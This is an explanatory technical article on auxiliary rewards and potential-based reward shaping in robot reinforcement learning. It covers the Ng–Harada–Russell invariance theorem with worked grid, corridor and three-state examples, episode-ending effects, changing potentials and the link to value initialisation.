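# Learned auxiliary rewards for robots and their effect on behaviour

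## What an auxiliary reward is and why robots are given one

An auxiliary reward is a reward signal that engineers add to the one that defines a robot's task, either to help the robot learn faster or to influence how it does the task. Engineers use auxiliary rewards in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores for them, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Auxiliary rewards have helped train robots to walk, steer, grasp and assemble. For a long time engineers wrote them by hand, and many still do, but algorithms can now also produce them. Some algorithms evolve reward functions, some adjust them while the robot trains, and others obtain them from a language model or from video of the task.

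### A robot that must reach a goal

For example, a small robot might start in the top left corner of a floor of 20 by 20 squares and have to reach the bottom right corner. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, uses this layout as a test problem. The robot's *state* is its situation at a given moment, here the square it occupies. Its *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Each move brings a *reward*, here 1 for entering the goal square and 0 for any other move. This is the primary reward because it specifies only the task.

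The robot has to maximise the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a robot that takes a shortest route of 38 moves earns a return of 0.99³⁷, or about 0.69. A robot that arrives on its 200th move earns about 0.14. Discounting therefore makes the short route better, even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

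A *value function* gives the robot's expected return from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action there, Q(s, a), if it follows a given policy afterwards. An *optimal policy* has the highest value from every state, and there can be several. On an open floor, for example, every route that heads only right and down takes 38 moves, so these routes are equally good.

At the start the robot does not know these values and has to estimate them. A common method corrects the estimate after each move:

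Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If all estimates start at zero, the bracket stays at zero until the robot enters the goal square. Until then the robot learns nothing and moves at random, taking about 3,000 moves on average to cross this floor from corner to corner, counting bumps into the walls. The first arrival corrects only the estimate for the final move. The robot must make many more trips before the corrections spread back to the starting corner.

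The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which actions led to a reward or penalty. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) illustrates it with soccer. A player who gets credit or blame only after a goal must divide it among a long string of actions, and learning is slow when the game has many states.

Most robot tasks are far larger than a grid. In one task from *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm must pick up a table leg, carry it to a hole and screw it in. Random motor commands will almost never do this. An extra reward for bringing the leg closer to the hole gives the arm something to learn from long before its first success. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*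 (2026) similarly advises using dense rewards for progress when successful attempts are rare, because they ease both early exploration and credit assignment.

Yin and colleagues take another approach, which relies mostly on the choice of starting states. Their simulated episodes begin from thousands of different arrangements, some with the leg already in the gripper or partly in the hole, so that the arm succeeds early and often. According to the review of earlier work in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), many recent papers on robots use only a sparse reward for the outcome, though much research still goes into denser rewards because they make learning more efficient.

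### The shaped reward and its parts

Adding auxiliary reward to guide or speed learning is *reward shaping*, and the total on which the robot trains is the *shaped reward*:

R = R_primary + Σ w_k R_aux,k

Each R_aux,k is one auxiliary term and w_k is its weight. The robot on the grid might have a single term, the number of squares a move brings it closer to the goal, with a weight of 0.1. Theoretical papers often use F for the whole weighted sum, which gives R′ = R + F.

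An algorithm can learn different parts of this formula. It can keep the terms fixed and learn their weights. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, describes a version in which the weight is a function of state and action, so the same term can matter a lot in some situations and not at all in others. An algorithm can also learn a term, such as a model that estimates task progress from camera images. Or it can produce the whole reward function, as evolutionary methods do, in which case the primary reward may be used only in the score that ranks the candidates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of rewards that change during training, groups methods into families that include weights tuned by an outer optimisation, rewards learned from human preferences, and rewards that come from large pretrained models.

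Real reward functions can be long. The one for walking robots in *Shape Your Body* (2026) has 23 weighted terms. Two of them reward the robot for matching a commanded velocity, and these come closest to a primary reward. The larger has a weight of 2.0 and equals exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the velocity error, so it is highest for a perfect match and falls to 37% of that when the robot is off by half a metre per second. Two more terms give a small reward for staying alive, which means not having fallen. The other 19 are penalties for things like tilting, bouncing vertically and moving the joints far from their normal pose. The designers also stop the main part of the sum from going below zero, so once the penalties outweigh the tracking reward, worse behaviour on that step does not reduce that part of the sum further.

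### Learning aids and wanted conduct

Designers add auxiliary terms for two reasons. The first is to speed up learning. For example, a designer may add a term for distance to the goal only because the robot would otherwise take too long to find it. Once the robot reaches the goal reliably, the term is no longer needed, and ideally the final behaviour is the same as it would have been without the term. The second reason is to shape how the finished robot behaves. A penalty on jerky motion, which can damage the hardware, should keep affecting behaviour for as long as the robot runs. Terms that encourage low energy use or collision avoidance serve the same purpose.

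Papers often put both into one sum without comment. The reward that Yin and colleagues use for all their tasks has five parts:

- a bonus for success
- a term for the object's distance to its goal
- a term for the gripper's distance to the object
- a penalty on large or rapidly changing actions
- a penalty on unsafe or physically invalid states

The first is the primary reward, the next two are learning aids, and the last two encourage the desired behaviour. The researchers report that performance hardly depends on the exact weights, but their varied starting states already make the task much easier to discover, so the result may not hold for a robot that always starts from the same place. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar mixture, with a bonus for success, a shaping term, and penalties on action size, joint movement, collisions and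 elapsed time. The time penalty may be there to speed up learning or because somebody wants a fast robot, and the formula is the same in both cases.

The terminology can be confusing. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) distinguishes rewards for conduct from rewards that aid learning, but it calls only the first kind "auxiliary" and includes the second in the "base" reward. It combines the base and auxiliary rewards as (1 − w)·r_base + w·r_aux. Dividing by 1 − w gives r_base + (w/(1 − w))·r_aux, which has the same best policies. With w = 0.25, the conduct reward therefore has a third of the weight of the base reward.

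Aids make a task easier to learn, but conduct terms can make it harder, since a robot that is still searching for a solution moves clumsily and is penalised for it, while a robot that stands still saves energy. Freitag and colleagues trained robots on four simulated manipulation tasks with w = 0.25. Robots trained on the full sum from the beginning succeeded 62.1% of the time. Those trained on the base reward first, with the conduct terms added only when progress had levelled off, succeeded 97.6% of the time. The averages rest on three random seeds per setting, but the gap is large, and it appeared even though conduct had the smaller weight. At higher conduct weights, success fell under both schemes, so the delay reduced the conflict without removing it.

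Auxiliary rewards used as learning aids are usually reduced as training proceeds. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* suggests using a distance-to-goal reward early, then tapering it off as the robot learns the final objective.

It can matter whether a conduct term is written as a penalty or a reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that designers nearly always write such terms as penalties, which caused a problem in that project. Its training method enforces limits by scaling down the robot's reward whenever the robot breaks one, as though the episode might have ended there. The scaling applies to the whole sum, including penalties, so a robot that broke a limit also received a smaller penalty for power use. The designers fixed this by replacing every penalty with a bounded positive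 reward for the conduct they wanted.

### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding successive approximations to a behaviour. He first tried shaping by hand in 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, where he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl. The term first appeared in print in 1951, in an article by Skinner on teaching animals. Papers on reinforcement learning, including one by Harutyunyan and colleagues, often illustrate shaping with a rat that Skinner could get to press a lever only by rewarding any movement towards it. However, Peterson found in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that Skinner did no shaping by hand with the lever-pressing rats in his 1938 book.

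That article describes how to train a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then moves to a higher line and rewards only that. The analogy with robots is weaker than the shared word suggests, because Skinner's dog soon stopped earning anything for the first small lift of its head, while a robot trained on a weighted sum with fixed weights keeps earning reward for small steps towards the goal throughout training.

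Robot researchers took up the idea in the early 1990s. Lu and colleagues trace it to Gullapalli and Barto, who trained a robot to press keys on a keyboard in 1992. Mataric applied it to groups of mobile robots in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) and summarised the main experiment in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996). Four robots had to collect pucks and carry them home. They already had behaviours such as searching, homing and resting, and had to learn which to use based on whether they were holding a puck, at home, or near another robot, and whether it was simulated night.

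Mataric compared three kinds of reward. The first was given only for dropping a puck at home, and the second for reaching each of several separate goals. The third added "progress estimators", which for instance rewarded a robot with a puck for getting nearer to home. After 15 minutes, averaged over twenty trials each, the robots had learned at most a third of the correct policy with the single reward, at least half with several goals, and at least two thirds with the progress estimators. The robots with the single reward also used a different learning algorithm, so only the comparison between the second and third rewards isolates the effect of the reward. That comparison is an early measurement on real hardware of how much auxiliary reward can speed up learning.

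In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) trained simulated and real robots to perform behaviours that the designers had fixed in advance. They used "shaping" to cover the order of training as well as the reward, and they got the best results when both the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour. They later worked with Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues on a method for developing robots by training, described in *Incremental Robot Shaping*. *Incremental Robot Shaping* treats the program that gives rewards as a specification of the desired behaviour, which learning then translates into a working controller. A trained robot can therefore fail to do what its designers want either because it didn't learn the behaviour they specified or because they specified the wrong behaviour.

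### What the added reward may change

An auxiliary reward can easily teach a robot the wrong behaviour. Suppose the designer of the robot on the grid gives it a reward of 1 for every move right or down, since those moves lead to the goal, and leaves the goal reward at 1. A robot that walks straight to the goal now has a return of about 32. A robot that alternates between stepping right and left never reaches the goal, but it collects 1 on every other move and has a return of about 50. The goal reward would have to be about 27 before walking to the goal gave the higher return. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this auxiliary reward on their grid, and over 50 runs the robot's performance got worse as training went on, because it had discovered such a cycle.

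For any method of learning auxiliary rewards, this raises the question of whether a robot trained with the added signal ends up doing what the primary reward alone would have favoured. The designer hopes that it does when the auxiliary reward is a learning aid. A conduct term is meant to change the robot's behaviour, but only in the intended way. For example, the designer may want the robot to take a smoother route to the goal, but not to stay where it is.

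Some added rewards, in particular those built from a potential function, provably leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. But robots train for a limited time and seldom reach an optimal policy, so experiments are also needed to show how an auxiliary reward affects behaviour. The natural experiment uses a primary-only control, a second robot that trains on the primary reward alone with everything else equal. However, designers add auxiliary rewards mostly where robots learn too slowly from the primary reward alone, and there the control may never find the goal. Its failure shows that the robot needed help, but not whether the added reward also changed which behaviour is best.

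## When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. For about half of each circle it rode towards the goal and earned reward, and for the other half it rode away without punishment. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their diagnosis that the reward function had favoured the circling.

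So the learning algorithm had worked, and the problem was the auxiliary reward, as it was for the robot that kept stepping right and left on the grid. An obvious fix is to penalise the robot for losing progress by as much as it is rewarded for making it. Discounting complicates this, because a penalty that comes one step later counts slightly less than the reward it should cancel.

### The theorem and its proof

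Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of repair that always works. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. It might be minus the distance to the goal, for instance, so that it rises as the robot gets closer. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the robot then receives, on top of its primary reward,

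F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem holds for any Markov decision process, meaning an environment in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action. The same policies are optimal under the primary reward R and the shaped reward R + F, even if the potential is inaccurate. A designer who mistakes the direction of the goal, for example, will probably only slow the robot's learning.

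To prove this, suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards contribute the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later term, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded and γ is less than 1, the first of these shrinks to nothing as T grows, which leaves

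G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Here G is the original return and G′ is the shaped return. The robot can't change the state it starts in, so shaping lowers the return of every behaviour from that state by the same amount, and the best behaviour stays the same.

Averaging over chance events gives V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen points out that these equations hold for every policy, not only optimal ones. This makes the theorem more useful in practice, because trained robots are rarely optimal. If a policy falls 0.05 short of the best possible shaped return from some state, it also falls exactly 0.05 short of the best primary return from that state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse: if a change of reward shifts the return of every trajectory by an amount that depends only on its starting state, the change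 must be potential-based.

### A three-state example

A robot starts in state A, where its only move is to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal G, which ends the episode. The primary reward is 1 for reaching G, and γ is 0.9. Going straight to the goal takes two moves and has a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going back and forth between A and B forever has a return of 0.

Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every move from A to B. The direct route earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The loop earns 0.5 on every other move, so its return is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63. Because the loop now earns more than the direct route, the best policy is to keep looping and never reach the goal.

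A potential can give similar encouragement without this effect. Let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and moving back gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The move back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.45 and each loop adds up to zero. Moving from B to G gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the direct route is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9.

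| Added reward | Return for looping | Return for going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 for each move from A to B | 2.63 | 1.4 |
| Potential-based, with Φ(B) = 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both potential-based returns equal the original ones here because Φ(A) is zero. Had it been 2, both would have been lower by 2.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget, but omitting it can change the best behaviour. Suppose the designer sets Φ(B) = 3 and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward. Each move to B then adds 3 and each move back subtracts 3, but the subtraction comes a step later and counts as only 2.7. The loop is worth 0.3/0.19, or about 1.58, while the direct route is worth 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.2, so the robot should loop. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) add in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the formula must use the same γ as the learning algorithm.

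In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a one-sided bonus like the one in the bicycle example. Their simulated agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid to a goal, passing through a single opening in a wall or a strip of lava. The bonus rewarded every increase in a potential but did not penalise decreases. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares would yield about 2.0 in discounted reward, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

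These agents saw only a small patch of the grid around themselves, but the original theorem concerns policies that depend on the full state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the guarantee still holds. The cancellation happens along each path the agent takes, regardless of how much of the grid it can see.

### Other forms of added reward

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if no potential function produces F, then for some transition probabilities and some primary reward, no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input variables for machine learning, restates this result in full.

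Under the converse, an added reward that is not potential-based can still leave the best behaviour unchanged in some tasks. In the three-state example, a bonus for moving from A to B makes looping the better choice only if it is larger than about 0.21, so a bonus of 0.1 does no harm even though it is not potential-based. With γ = 0.99, however, the limit drops to about 0.02, and the same bonus would teach the robot to loop. A designer who uses such a bonus has to know enough about the task to work out the limit, which is seldom possible for a real robot.

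Doubling the primary reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, as Ng and colleagues point out, because multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Doubling amounts to adding F = R, which is usually not potential-based. The converse still holds because it only requires that, for each F that is not potential-based, adding F changes the best policy in some task, whereas here F is chosen to match the task.

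*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that knowing which moves are possible, such as that a robot cannot jump from one room to a distant one, often doesn't widen the choice of added rewards. For certain maps of possible moves, bounded potential-based rewards are still the only additions that preserve the optimal policies for every environment that fits the map and every primary reward. Knowing the exact transition probabilities does widen the choice. Grześ (2017) observes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that one could then choose F so that its expected value is the same for every state and action, which would leave the optimal policy unchanged in a task that never ends.

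Most auxiliary rewards in use are not potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by a large language model, states that its rewards do not guarantee policy invariance because they omit the discount correction and may include terms such as a penalty for making no progress. It also warns about bonuses the robot can collect only once. Such a bonus rules out endless loops, but it can still change the best route, for example by making a detour through a side room worth the time.

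Conduct terms, such as a penalty on energy use, are meant to change which behaviour is best. By the theorem, a potential-based reward can't do this. If somebody rewrote the energy penalty as a difference of potentials, perhaps hoping to make training safer, the best policy would use as much energy as it did without the penalty.

### The end of an episode

The proof above relied on the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinking to nothing. In most robot training it doesn't, because episodes stop after a limited number of moves. Grześ showed that if an episode ends after N moves, the shaped return is

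G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The robot's actions influence where the episode ends, so the extra term can change the best policy. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a primary reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a primary reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Ignoring the previous state's potential, which is the same for both, entering the first yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ. The robot therefore gets more total reward from the state with no primary reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every robot is trained with a larger γ.

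The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. This cancels whatever the robot has gained from rising potentials along the way. The state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that only pass through it. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the added reward for the final move to zero instead, but this fails because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier, in the states that lead to the two endings.

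When γ equals 1, rewards are not discounted, and the theorem needs more assumptions. Klassen's version requires a final state that the robot is certain to reach under any policy and where no more reward is available. Grześ shows that all final states may then share one constant potential instead of zero, because the constant adds the same amount to every episode's total reward.

A constant reward for every step can change the best behaviour if the task can end. If γ is 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 per step is the same as a potential of −2 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. In a task that never ends, the bonus adds 2 to every return and so leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The three-state task does end, and there the loop earns 0.2/0.1 = 2 while the direct route earns only 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 1.28, so the robot does better by not finishing. If the potential at G were set to zero, as Grześ requires,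 the final move would bring an added reward of 2 instead of 0.2, and the direct route would earn 2.9, again 0.9 more than the loop. Many walking robots receive a constant bonus of this kind for staying alive. Designers use it to discourage falling, but it also discourages any other early ending.

Researchers disagree about what potential to give the last state when a time limit cuts an episode short. Grześ treats that state as final and sets its potential to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, who cut their episodes off after 324 steps, keep its potential. The right choice depends on how the learning algorithm handles the cut-off. If it assigns no value to the future after that point, the potential has to be zero. Many algorithms instead add an estimate of what the robot would have earned by carrying on. That estimate comes from shaped values, so it is already lower by Φ(s_T), and the potential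 must stay in place to balance it. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment, the choice could make little difference, since 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04 and the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the robot is learning, for instance as a progress model sees more data. Researchers long assumed that the robot could not settle on a policy until the potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, provided the added reward has the form

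F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the robot arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The same telescoping argument applies, as long as the program uses one number for each visit, both when it rewards the arrival and when it charges for the departure. Suppose that in the three-state example the potential of B falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while the robot is there. If the program charges the new value when the robot leaves, the robot has received 0.45 for arriving and pays back only 0.27 after discounting. It keeps 0.18, and if this happened regularly, looping would pay again.

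Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that never converged. A simulated agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one version, every state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents found the 41-step route in both versions. As expected, they took longer than agents without shaping, since the potentials were either uninformative or misleading. The experiment confirms the theorem under deliberately bad conditions, but it provides little evidence about large neural networks, because the maze is small enough for a table to hold a separate value for every state.

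More recent methods depend on this extension. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on it to keep improving a potential throughout training, and also relies on the rule that final states have zero potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), the potential is η times the learner's current estimate of the state's value, so it changes with every update. The process still converges for suitable values of η. At convergence, the shaped value equals the original optimal value V* minus the potential. Since the potential is η times the shaped value, the shaped value is V*/(1 + η).

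Many algorithms that train large networks learn repeatedly from stored moves, and the potential may have changed since those moves were stored. Many also rescale rewards during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats both as conditions to check before relying on the guarantee that the best behaviour is unchanged.

### Potentials that depend on the action

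A potential over states alone cannot directly express a designer's advice about actions, such as "turn left here". In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action. The added reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the action the robot takes next.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the potential Φ depends on the action as well as the state, the robot has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's shaped value before it picks the action with the highest value. The shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted differs from one action to another and can change their order.

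In the three-state example, going from B to the goal has a value of 1, and going back to A has a value of 0.81, since the robot can still reach the goal two moves later. If the designer recommends the goal by giving that action a potential of 0.5 and going back a potential of 0, the shaped values are 0.5 and 0.81. A robot that picked the larger value would go back to A, against the designer's advice. Adding the potentials back restores the values to 1 and 0.81, and the robot goes to the goal. Behboudian and colleagues found that a method for turning arbitrary advice into a changing potential of this type handles this correction incorrectly, which a later section discusses.

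### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem is about which policies are best, and a robot trained for a limited time may not reach any of them. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that shaped and unshaped policies differ during training, even when both learners are heading for the same optimum. These differences matter if the robot can damage itself while it learns.

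Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured one such difference by comparing training on the primary reward alone with training on potentials based on the distance to the goal, with ten runs per condition. A potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This potential was negative everywhere except in final states, where it had to be zero, and lava is a final state. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore brought an immediate added reward of about 0.5, against about 0.12 for the best step forward. Over a whole episode, the added rewards come to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has just begun to learn has no reliable estimate of the total reward for an episode, so it responds to the immediate reward.

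In some of their runs, agents got permanently stuck in loops. This happened in the task with a wall instead of lava and a view of only 5 by 5 squares, when the potential was based on the shortest path around obstacles. One possible cause was that a negative potential gives a small positive reward for standing still, equal to (γ − 1)Φ(s) per step. Standing still forever earns a total of −Φ(s₀), the same amount the added reward contributes on a successful trip. This does not change the optimum, but it might still interfere with learning. The researchers tested this explanation by raising all non-final potentials by 1, which turned the small reward into a small penalty. Agents still got stuck, so this term alone does not explain the failure.

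Policy invariance also does not determine which of several equally good policies the robot learns. Adding a potential leaves the many shortest routes across the open grid tied, but it changes what the robot tries early on, which can determine the route it learns. The designer may care which route that is, for example if one runs along the top of a staircase and the primary reward does not account for the staircase.

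With several learners the effect can be large, as Devlin and Kudenko found in a game for two agents. The first agent could choose a safe branch that gave a reward of 5. Otherwise both agents had to pick an action, and they received 10 if their actions matched and −10 if they didn't. The safe outcome and the matching outcomes are all Nash equilibria, where neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Potential-based rewards preserve the set of equilibria but can change which one the agents learn. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint policy in less than 10% of cases. They learned it more often with random potentials, which contained no information about the game, because the added noise changed what they explored.

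Finally, a potential may not speed up learning at all. In the lava task, the straight-line potential gave no detectable advantage over the primary reward alone, because the straight line often runs through the lava. The shortest-path potential led to faster learning than either, with both sizes of view, though the weakest of these comparisons was only just statistically significant (corrected p = 0.0499). Both potentials satisfy the theorem, but the shortest-path potential gives more information about how to reach the goal.

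## How auxiliary rewards speed learning

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that theorists have only partly analysed how much shaping speeds up learning. An auxiliary reward can help because it arrives sooner than the primary reward, so credit passes back through fewer steps. It can also steer the robot's exploration or act as a better starting estimate of the values the robot has to learn.

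### A corridor of 20 steps

Suppose a robot has to walk along a corridor from square 0 to square 20. It can step left or right, except in square 0, where it can only step right. It receives a reward of 1 for entering square 20 and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. It steps at random until it has learned something.

Let hᵢ be the average number of steps the robot needs to get from square i to square i + 1. From square 0 it needs one. From any other square, half the time it steps right immediately. Otherwise it steps back, has to return to square i, and then faces the same choice again:

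hᵢ = 1 + ½(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ), so hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + 2

The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39, which add up to 20² = 400 steps. A robot that is rewarded for each step to the right, and follows that reward from the beginning, needs 20 steps. In a corridor twice as long, the totals are 1,600 and 40, so the reward saves more steps when the goal is further away.

If the robot learns as it did on the grid, its first arrival raises only the estimate for the final step, from square 19. On the second trip it wanders until it reaches square 19 again, which raises the estimate for stepping right from square 18. Each later trip raises the estimate for one more square back. If the robot always picks the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random, the second trip takes 362 steps on average, the third takes 326, and the twentieth is the first that is certain to be direct. Together, the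 twenty trips take about 3,060 steps, compared with 400 for the guided robot.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a similar chain of states, whose size is set by two numbers, n₁ and n₂. A learner with a bonus for exploring but no shaping needs n₁ successful trips, or n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) steps. A learner that has the same bonus and also learns a shaping reward needs at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 steps, because after one success the shaping reward indicates the best action in each state. Since both learners have the exploration bonus, the second is faster because it passes credit back more quickly.

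### The ideal potential

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal value function V* as the potential. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

E[r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This difference is the *advantage* of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The robot no longer needs to look ahead, because it can find the best action by comparing the average immediate reward of each one.

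In the corridor, the value of a square d steps from the goal is 0.99ᵈ⁻¹. With this value as the potential, a step to the right always earns zero. A step to the left from ten squares away earns 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰ − 0.99⁹, or about −0.018. The robot is therefore penalised for the mistake immediately, even if it has never seen the goal.

A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, but an approximation can also help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Westenbroek and colleagues, who trained directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. Their main case study was balancing a pole on a cart, using a value function obtained in simulation. When the value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor so that the robot looked further ahead.

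The penalty of 0.018 is small, and a noisy robot might need many tries to detect it. Littman et al. (2022) recommend rewards that make the best action easy to distinguish and require little lookahead. A potential can help only with the lookahead, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

### Shaping as a starting estimate

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. Learner A receives potential-based rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a). Learner B receives only the primary reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same sequence of moves, they make identical corrections to their estimates at every step.

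The proof is by induction. At the start, B's estimates exceed A's by exactly Φ(s). Suppose this still holds just before a move from s to s′. In Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate in the next state, A's correction is α times

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, ·) − Q_A(s, a)

B's correction is α times

r + γ max [Q_A(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. B's estimates therefore still exceed A's by Φ(s) after the move.

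The learners also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between estimates within a state, because Φ(s) cancels out of those differences. The usual rules for choosing actions meet this condition. These include picking the action with the highest estimate, picking it except for occasional random moves, and choosing with probabilities that depend on the differences. Wiewiora extends the result to several related algorithms, including ones that pass credit back over many steps.

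So for a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, the whole gain from a fixed potential comes from better starting estimates. The designer could enter the potentials in the table and leave the reward unchanged. The better starting estimates explain both the faster credit and the better exploration. In the corridor, a robot could start with V*(s) as its estimate for both actions in each square. Trying a step right leaves the estimate for that action unchanged, but trying a step left lowers the estimate for stepping left. The robot therefore steps left at most once from each square, so even its first trip takes at most 58 steps.

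The equivalence is less useful for a neural network, whose starting estimates are hard to set state by state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it also fails if the potential changes during training. They also found that even a perfect potential can be of little use if it doesn't suit the learner's starting estimates. On a 25-by-25 grid, a learner given the ideal potential V* learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

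This happens because the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. With γ = 0.95 and a starting estimate of −1, the threshold is −0.05. Far from the goal, a step in the wrong direction brings a penalty of less than 0.01, so it raises the estimate and the robot tends to repeat it. With a starting estimate of 1, the threshold is 0.05, and even correct steps lower the estimate. The robot then has to try every action, often several times, before the correct ones have the highest estimates.

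Müller and Kudenko's remedy adds a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which shifts the reward for every ordinary step by a fixed amount. They tried several shifts for each starting estimate on the grid, with a reward only at the goal and a potential based on the distance to it. Although all these potentials ranked the states in the same order, only the shift that matched the starting estimate led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. In a version with a reward of −1 per step, even the correct shift failed in some runs, because the shift made ending the episode anywhere so rewarding that the robot kept returning to places where the time limit had once stopped it.

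### Estimates of the time saved

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of a task by its *reward horizon*, the number of steps the robot must look ahead to identify the best next action from any state in the *critical region*. This region consists of the states that an optimal policy visits. The definition also requires that the returns not be too noisy compared with the gap between the best plan and the alternatives.

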